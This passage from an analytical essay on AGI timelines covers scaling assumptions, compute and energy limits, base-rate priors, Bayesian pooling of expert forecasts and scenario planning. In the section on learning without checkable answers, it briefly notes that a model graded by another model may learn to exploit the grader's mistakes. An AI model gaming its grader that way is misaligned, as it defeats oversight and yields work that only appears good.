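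Suppose a company gains 15 index points a year. At first, 3 points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of extra tokens, and later the proportions reverse. Its progress in predicting text is then four times as fast, but the index still rises in a straight line. OpenAI's history fits the early phase, when most of the gain comes from better use of tokens. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

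The explanation remains a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. For now, loss falling seven times faster is not a good reason to multiply a capability trend by seven. The loss figures do show that pretraining had not stalled in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

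A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true if AI does a large share of the work while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between them. But the October report should count for more until Google publishes newer figures, because it included measurements, and an executive describing recent successes has a reason to make them sound impressive. The report also makes METR's estimate harder to generalize. A doubling at Anthropic and no measurable change at Google could both be accurate, so a forecast for the whole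 industry should not use Anthropic's figure alone.

### Checks to run on a trend line

1. **Does the break survive a different choice of data?** Epoch AI tests for acceleration in four ways: using only record-setting models, using the main numbered releases, carrying the best score forward each day, and drawing a straight line between records. The last guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. A break that appears in only one version is weak evidence.
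2. **What happens if the line starts a year earlier or later?** Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on the ECI and October on METR's time horizon, where it was 40% instead of 90%. A line that starts in 2022 averages the two periods, and one that starts in 2025 has few models to fit. Forecasters should publish the dates that both produce.
3. **How many tasks can the best models still fail?** When few remain, a handful of results can double or halve the score. It is better to report the whole interval, as Cotra did with 5.3 to 66 hours, and move to a harder test before extending the line.
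4. **Which dates are left after removing one source?** Without METR's Anthropic estimate, the November forecast loses its February 2027 date and some of the support for its research taste method. Anthropic's automation chart still points to late 2027 and the labor uplift figures to mid-2028. Without Anthropic's data of any kind, much less of the case for 2027 remains.

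## What continued scaling depends on, and how each part could fail

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. Assumption-based planning, which began at the RAND Corporation with military plans, is a way to find out what a plan or forecast depends on. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps. Planners list their assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (events could plausibly overturn them). For each of these, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. They then look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

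The most dangerous assumptions are often ones nobody has written down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would last. He was surprised but agreed that the company should think about a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished.

Forecasts for different dates depend on different assumptions. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a forecast of AGI in 2027 depends mostly on data centers already under construction. A forecast for 2030 based on scaling depends on much more. Compute and investment must keep growing, and there must be enough training data. Reinforcement learning must work on tasks without checkable answers, researchers must keep finding more efficient methods, and better benchmark scores must turn into useful work.

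### Compute: chips, memory and electricity

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading companies have increased their training compute faster than chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer.

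Chip production has already run into two bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the first, in late 2024, was packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. The manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and the bottleneck became high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production.

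Electricity could be a longer-lasting limit. The insurance broker Howden estimates that power to US data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. To stay at that share through 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid, which Howden considers unlikely. Local opposition adds to the problem. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data center capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

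However, Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has enough energy but has difficulty connecting new data centers to the grid. Technology companies can partly avoid this problem by building their own power plants. The 191 gigawatts is about 100 times the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so many projects could fail without stopping the leading companies. So far, these companies have found ways around the shortages. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The shortages seem more likely to slow the growth of compute than to end it.

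### Money

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The largest cloud companies' capital spending is overtaking the cash from their operations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that this would happen in the third quarter. Further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds much faster than a company can build a data center.

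But AI developers could keep increasing their compute for a while even if total spending stalled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a crash, they could rent more of the rest, probably at lower prices.

A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, optimistically projects that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it was written. A burst bubble might cut that to a third. The projection implies that compute grows roughly threefold a year, so the crash would delay that growth by about a year. This is one commenter's rough estimate, and a crash that also destroyed the developers' revenue would do more damage.

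### Training data

Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year and 56 times as much after five years, which is far faster than people write it. According to the same forum comment, the supply of text will be "plausibly in some trouble" at 2026 levels of compute and in much more trouble by 2028–2030.

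The comment also distinguishes a false scaling law from one that nobody can use. If developers run out of text, the formula may still correctly describe what more text would have done, but that is little help to someone whose plan depends on better models.

Developers can make more data themselves. For example, a model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, a program can check the answers, and the developer can train the next model on the correct solutions. The checker adds information the first model didn't have, so the process isn't circular. Pretraining loss fell at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that neither company had run out of useful data.

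The evidence on both sides is thin because companies don't disclose how much text they hold. Generated data and reinforcement learning are both most reliable where a program can check the results.

### Learning without checkable answers

Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Developers may have put less effort into models without reasoning, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much reinforcement learning contributes. Still, progress would slow a lot if reinforcement learning stopped helping.

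Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a research project was worth starting, and experts may still disagree. The internet doesn't contain many step-by-step records of such work either, so pretraining can't easily teach it. AI could therefore become superhuman on well-defined problems and remain a tool in jobs that consist mostly of deciding what to do. METR's finding in November that models designed no useful evaluations fits this prediction.

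Optimists reply that long projects consist of short steps, so greater reliability on short tasks will eventually make long ones possible. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step project 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes the project 82% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when someone already knows the steps, and choosing them is often the hard part.

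Developers can also have another model grade work that has no definite answer. The trained model may then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing better work. This is probably the most vulnerable of the six assumptions for a forecast of AGI, because AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, not only the parts a program can grade.

### More efficient methods

Common estimates suggest that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that is equivalent to increasing compute 15-fold each year. Epoch AI also found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between nine and 900 each year, depending on the level.

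These gains may become harder to find. AI companies have kept up the pace partly by hiring. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, far more than the field could supply. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute would mean fewer discoveries.

AI could make up for the shortage of researchers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled supports this, but Google DeepMind's steady capability index suggests it isn't happening everywhere.

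### From better scores to useful work

Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than companies' capacity to serve it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens people would use at a fixed price is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that customers find better models useful.

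Tokens are a poor measure of useful work, though. Google produces huge numbers of them for search summaries, and an agent may use far more tokens than a chatbot to do the same job. Speeding up one part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole, because the rest takes as long as before. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer becomes only about 1.8 times as productive (1/(0.5 + 0.05)).

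This assumption matters less for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. A company can use a new model on its own research long before hospitals or law firms adopt it. But it still needs outside customers to pay for its next data centers.

### Choosing the signposts

Each threshold below is a judgment, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different one, as long as they choose it before the result is known.

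| Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | The computing power of new AI chips grows less than 1.5-fold over four quarters |
| Money keeps coming | OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending both grow less than 1.5-fold in a year |
| Training data suffices | Two much larger pretraining runs in a row fail to lower loss on newly written text |
| Reinforcement learning generalizes | At the end of 2027 METR still finds no AI-designed evaluation useful, although time horizons on checkable tasks have kept doubling |
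| Methods keep improving | The cost of matching the previous year's best capability score falls less than threefold in a year |
| Scores turn into useful work | At the end of 2027 more than 80% of Google DeepMind's code changes still need a person to steer or contribute (88% in October 2026) |

The first threshold covers four quarters because a single bad reading can be a false alarm. For example, Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

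### Why inputs can't grow at this pace much past 2030

Even if nothing goes wrong before 2030, the current growth of compute will become very hard to sustain. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they use each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

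Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would be $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of today's world output. Nobody could pay for that unless AI had begun to make the economy grow much faster.

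By this argument, AI progress will slow unless AI automates enough work and research by around 2030 to sustain it. A forecaster who accepts this should expect the yearly chance of AGI to be highest while compute is growing fastest, and lower afterwards.

The date of the slowdown is uncertain. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

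Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that growth would slow sooner. A company can rent chips almost immediately, but a large data center takes years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five years. Investors therefore wait longer at each stage to see whether the last investment paid off. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

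That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would start from growth of 2.2 times a year, but growth has since been closer to three times a year. Companies can also shorten the wait for data centers. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. The argument may still apply when companies need new chip factories. But people have underestimated the growth of compute before. 80,000 Hours notes that the 2022 superforecasters' forecasts of training compute had already proved wrong by early 2025.

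If companies kept spending the same amount on their largest training run each year, the computing power they could buy would still grow by about 49% a year as chips improved. A thousandfold increase in training compute would then take 17 years, compared with a little over four at the present rate. Better methods could add to the gains from compute, so AGI could still arrive in the 2030s or 2040s without any explosive growth before it.

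### Earlier claims that scaling had hit a wall

People have predicted the end of scaling several times. Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The same year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. About a year later, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about the example.

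The claims of late 2024 had better evidence. Journalists reported that new models at several leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On December 20, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's next major model was behind schedule. The same day, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, up from about 2% for the best earlier models.

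The pessimists were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, which barely improved until 2026. But reinforcement learning took over as the main source of improvement, so those who concluded that AI progress as a whole was ending were wrong.

When one method of scaling stalls, a replacement may not turn up. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall, so forecasters could already see the replacement. Anyone judging a new claim of a wall should check whether a replacement is already visible. Generated data is already in use and could help if text runs short, but no replacement has yet proved itself if reinforcement learning fails on work that requires judgment.

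### How the assumptions combine

Suppose a forecast needs five assumptions to hold and each has a 90% chance. The chance that all five hold depends on how their failures are related. It is 59% (0.9⁵) if the assumptions are independent, 90% if they all hold or all fail together, and 50% if no two can fail at once.

The assumptions about scaling are not independent. If better models stop producing useful work, revenue will suffer and investors will probably stop paying for compute. Suppose there is a 90% chance that models keep becoming more useful. If they do, there is a 95% chance that funding continues, and if they don't, the chance is 45%, so the overall chance that funding continues is 90%. The chance that both assumptions hold is 90% × 95% = 85.5%, compared with 81% if they were independent.

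An analyst should therefore estimate how likely each assumption is to hold *given that the earlier ones have held*, and multiply those probabilities. Otherwise, a longer list can make a forecast look worse. For example, replacing "compute keeps growing" with separate 90% assumptions about chips, memory and electricity would cut that part of the forecast from 90% to 73% without any new evidence.

Multiplying the probabilities is also wrong when one assumption can make up for the failure of another. More efficient methods can partly replace compute, and reinforcement learning can partly replace new text. The table shows how much this matters if all six assumptions are independent and 90% likely.

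| What scaling needs | Chance it continues |
|---|---|
| All six assumptions | 53% |
| Money, useful work, either compute or methods, and either data or reinforcement learning | 79% |
| Money, useful work, reinforcement learning, and either compute or methods | 72% |

The third row is for an analyst who thinks more text can't teach a model judgment but reinforcement learning doesn't need more text. The second and third rows overstate how well one input can replace another. Researchers need compute to find better methods, and reinforcement learning works better on a model that has learned more in pretraining, so each substitute becomes less effective if the input it replaces stays scarce for years.

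## Combining the evidence into one probability distribution

A forecaster can combine past cases, expert predictions and trend lines by starting with a probability drawn from past cases and adjusting it for each new piece of evidence. Every step needs judgment. Writing the judgments down as numbers makes it easier to find where two forecasters disagree and to notice when someone has counted the same evidence twice, though it doesn't make the judgments more accurate.

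### A starting probability

Based on 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance that it will arrive in the next ten. But the rule starts from an absurdly optimistic assumption, which the 70 years of failure only partly correct. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

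Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's framework has another setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, and the formula uses his usual value. His central choice is N = 300, which gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is only 2.6%.

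With N = 300, the failures hardly matter, because 70 of them lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade therefore can't justify that estimate by pointing to the failures so far. In this framework, they would have to think a reasonable person in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about 900 years.

A year is also a poor unit for a trial if some years contain much more research than others. Davidson's alternative is to count one trial each time researchers' total years of work on AI grow by 1%. He estimated from publication counts that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field.

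He also tried counting each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. His figures imply an average of about 64 such increases a year from 1956 to 2020. Since then, that compute has grown fivefold each year, which equals 162 increases a year.

| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI from 2020 to 2036 (Davidson) | Recalculated for ten years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A year, by Laplace's rule | 20% | 12% |
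| A year, with N = 300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1% more research effort | 8% | 5% |
| 1% more compute | 15% | 7–13% |

The last row gives 7% if compute growth slows sharply after 2030 and 13% if it stays fivefold throughout. Davidson's 15% is higher partly because he gave some weight to counting trials only from recent years, when computers first rivaled the brain. He weighted years, research effort and compute equally, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

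### The reference class problem

Choosing N means deciding which past cases AGI resembles. Any new technology belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and nothing in the data shows which class is the right one. Davidson tried several:

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI in ten years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 3% or 8% |
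| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4% |

Davidson thinks the ambitious technologies are the most informative class. But his 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, are all successes, so he had to guess how much to allow for the failures. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

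Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters seldom explain why the cases in their reference class belong together. They suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. The economist Robin Hanson predicted the timing of an AI revolution from the dates of earlier transformations such as farming and industry, but a different climate, or less coal in Europe, could have changed those dates substantially. Moore's law would more likely have survived such changes. A robust pattern can still be irrelevant to AGI, so it is better to try several reference classes and report the spread of their forecasts than to defend one.

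### Weighing a confident prediction

Suppose an analyst starts at 10% and then hears a chief executive say that AGI is coming soon. The executive would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because optimism helps to raise money. The new probability is:

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

If the executive would make a false claim only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 50%, even though the executive is equally confident in both cases.

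If the habitually optimistic executive instead says that AGI is *not* close, the probability falls to 2.7%. This is one reason to take seriously Google DeepMind's October report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, since the company had a commercial reason to report the opposite.

We can estimate how often someone makes false claims from their record and incentives. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders suggests that they often say "soon" too early, but not that they make things up. Expertise is a weaker guide than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth proposal should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism by any reasonable measure, but Dreyfus's criticism turned out to be more reliable.

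A change of mind can be better evidence than a long-held opinion. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. As a former doubter, he has less reason than a company leader to say this if it is false.

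New evidence can raise or lower a forecast, but the possible changes should average out to zero. In the first example, the executive says "soon" 63% of the time, which raises the analyst's probability from 10% to 14%. Otherwise, it falls to 2.7%. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is still 10%. So anyone who already expected METR to find faster progress at Anthropic should have changed their forecast only slightly when it did. Mowshowitz thinks many of November's revisions came from people catching up on evidence they had ignored for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls the revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Forecasters can guard against this by writing down, before they read a report, how each possible result would change their forecast.

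### Twenty experts can be worth fewer than two

If n experts make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information as 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent experts. A thousand would provide only as much as 1.7. If the correlation were 0.2, twenty experts would be equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, so finding people who rely on different evidence helps much more than finding more people.

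Suppose each expert's opinion, taken alone, would double the odds that AGI is coming soon. Twenty independent experts would then raise a 10% probability to above 99.99%. If their opinions instead had a correlation of 0.6, the twenty would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. They would multiply the odds by 2^1.6, or about three, and raise the probability to only 25%.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasters, but it must have been high in November. Patel cites the same METR report that moved Lifland and colleagues, and wrote the essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Deferring to other forecasters can also make opinions less independent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months for part of AI's effect on coding speed, although Anthropic's surveys suggested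 about three and a half, because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. That may well have improved his forecast, but an analyst who averages it with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

### Weight for every model being wrong

In the same August update, the three forecasters estimated when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each of them weighted three methods, which extrapolated METR's time horizons, the speed-up in coding and AI companies' revenue. The methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters' overall distributions did not:

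| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Much of the 40-year gap probably comes from forecasters' different views of how likely the trends are to fail. They can't get that probability from a model, so they have to choose it.

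### A worked distribution for the superhuman AI researcher

The example below estimates the chance that a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2040, assuming no deliberate slowdown. It has three cases, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Starting weight | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up: AI is making AI research much faster, and this continues | 20% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
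| Steady pace: recent trends continue, but research judgment lags | 50% | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Obstacle: the trend models are all wrong | 30% | 3% | 5% | 16% |

The speed-up dates allow for some delay beyond the 2027 and 2028 dates from the AI Futures Project's methods. The steady-pace dates roughly follow from extrapolating time horizons to a working year. The steady-pace case gets the most weight because simple trend extrapolation beat most forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

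The obstacle dates come from Laplace's rule. The rule gives too high a probability for AGI, but automating AI research is an easier goal. It reaches 20% in 2044, close to 2048, when Adamczewski's combined survey distribution for full automation reaches the same probability.

The next evidence, from autumn 2026, is METR's report and the predictions that followed it. These count as one piece of evidence because they share a source. Suppose the chance of seeing this evidence is 60% in the speed-up case and 30% in each of the other two.

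Tadepalli, who at first endorsed METR's findings, gives reasons not to put the 30% much lower. METR didn't rule out that extra compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 without extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

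Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they say. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest models. Tadepalli calculates from this that the models make each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress at most 1.12 times as fast.

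If the two effects multiply, they give 1.24 × 1.12 = 1.39, near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. However, OpenAI asked for a comparison of its latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

Multiplying the starting weights by 60%, 30% and 30% gives 12, 15 and 9. Dividing by their total of 36 gives new weights of 33% for speed-up, 42% for steady pace and 25% for obstacle. The chance by the end of 2028 is then:

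0.33 × 85% + 0.42 × 15% + 0.25 × 3% = 35%

The same calculation gives a 54% probability of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040. The median falls in 2030, but the 90th percentile doesn't come until the 2130s, because a quarter of the weight is on Laplace's rule. The late end of the distribution depends so completely on the obstacle case that the 2130s date isn't a sound basis for planning.

These figures don't apply to AGI. As Tadepalli points out, METR's report provides no evidence about how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that outperforms experts in everything else. A forecast for AGI needs a second distribution for the time between the two.

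### The sceptic and the believer

A sceptic and a believer can use the same method with different inputs:

| | Sceptic | Central | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (speed-up / steady / obstacle) | 5 / 45 / 50% | 20 / 50 / 30% | 50 / 40 / 10% |
| How many times likelier the autumn evidence is in the speed-up case | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Steady-pace chance by 2028 / 2030 / 2040 | 5 / 25 / 75% | 15 / 50 / 90% | 30 / 75 / 95% |
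| **Result by 2028** | **8%** | **35%** | **73%** |
| **Result by 2030** | **19%** | **54%** | **88%** |
| **Result by 2040** | **47%** | **75%** | **95%** |

To find out which inputs matter most, change one at a time in the central version:

| Input changed | Chance by 2028 with the sceptic's value | With the believer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 16% | 61% |
| Strength of the autumn evidence | 25% | 48% |
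| Steady-pace dates | 31% | 42% |

With these inputs, the starting weights matter about twice as much as the strength of the evidence. Agreeing on how to read METR's report would therefore settle only a minor part of the disagreement between the sceptic and the believer. They could resolve more by discussing why one of them gave the speed-up case 5% and the other 50% before the report came out.

Some well-known forecasters are closer together than this. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a probability of more than 50%, while Erdil gives it about 20%. At 50%, Kokotajlo's odds would be four times Erdil's, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%. The two agreed that the difference wasn't huge. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher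 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, well above the central version here.

Christiano is harder to place. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year. That event is much more demanding and has an earlier deadline, so he is probably closer to the believer.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

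An analyst who trusts the sceptic and the believer equally can average their probabilities. The main alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds and convert back. These results use the unrounded forecasts:

| Deadline | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 32% |
| 2030 | 53% | 57% |
| 2040 | 71% | 80% |

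Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging probabilities does. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5% as probabilities and 3.2% as log-odds. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average of probabilities falls only to 5.05%, but the average of log-odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reason for saying 0.1% rather than 1%, but a problem if she is overconfident. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the log-odds average 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the survey of AI researchers because so many of their fitted probabilities were almost 0% or 100%.

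*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the ordinary average of two experts' probabilities when the analyst doesn't know which expert to trust. If each has a 50% chance of being right, this average follows from the laws of probability.

The case for averaging log-odds is that it fits better with learning from evidence. An analyst could treat each expert's opinion as evidence and update on it, and ideally a pooling rule would give the same result as that update. According to *Support for geometric pooling*, when everyone starts from the same prior, a weighted average of probabilities can't do this except in trivial cases. Averaging log-odds is a form of geometric pooling, which isn't known to have the same limitation.

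When new evidence arrives, the pooled forecast can also depend on whether the analyst averages or updates first. Suppose two forecasters at 1% and 10% see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their log-odds gives 25% in either order. Averaging their probabilities gives 37% if the analyst averages first and 31% if the analyst updates first. Both orders give 37% if the analyst, when updating first, also gives more weight to the forecaster who better predicted the evidence, as the worked distribution did with its three cases.

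Neither kind of average can combine separate evidence properly. Suppose two experts both started at 10%, and each found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 50%. The combined evidence justifies 90%, but both averages give 50%. If the experts' errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, their evidence counts as much as that of 1.25 independent experts, and the combined probability is 63%.

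For AGI timelines, averaging probabilities is the better default, because forecasters mostly disagree about which account of AI progress is right. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when well-calibrated forecasters share an account and differ on details.

### How much weight past cases should keep

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI doesn't exist yet. An analyst in 2026 knows more than that, including that AI solves open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at leading companies. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, which some people consider the most important evidence.

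In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a reader calls the framework "useless" because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. That is too harsh, because setting N = 300 means giving a new field a 25% chance of building AGI within a century, which people can sensibly argue about.

The stronger objection is that good evidence makes the starting probability irrelevant, which is roughly true only when the evidence is very strong. If an analyst sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if AGI is close than if it isn't, a starting probability of 3% rises to 97% and one of 12% rises to 99%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, they rise to 6% and 21%, so the choice of reference class still matters a great deal.

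We therefore need to judge how strong the direct evidence is, and people have overrated it before, as the Dartmouth organizers did. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. The evidence that AI will take over more of AI research is now very strong, but the evidence for a particular year is much weaker. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's latest models have caught up with its rivals' on public benchmarks, although its research seems less automated than Anthropic's. This would be surprising if automation already determined who leads.

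An analyst doesn't need to decide in advance how far to discount past cases, because strong evidence reduces their influence automatically. If the autumn evidence had been 20 times more likely in the speed-up case, the obstacle case would have fallen from 30% to 6% in the central version, and the chance by 2028 would have risen to 73%, the same as the believer's. Even the sceptic would have reached 45%. But an analyst who starts with the obstacle case at 0% will keep it there, however long the superhuman AI researcher takes to arrive.

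## Scenarios for a world in which scaling stops working

The worked distribution for a superhuman AI researcher put 25% weight on an obstacle case, in which the trend models are all wrong. A government or company can't work out from that number what to prepare for. It would need to respond differently if larger models stopped getting better than if lenders stopped financing data centers. Scenario planning is a way to work out those differences in advance.

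### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A scenario is a consistent account of how one possible future could come about, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event by a date. Planners compare several scenarios to find out which of their plans would fail in each.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the early 1970s, explained the method in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. His team's early scenarios mostly combined high and low values of things managers already knew were uncertain, and the managers found them little help. In later scenarios, he first separated what was already determined from what was still open. As an example of a determined event, he noted that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people downstream can count on a flood within days.

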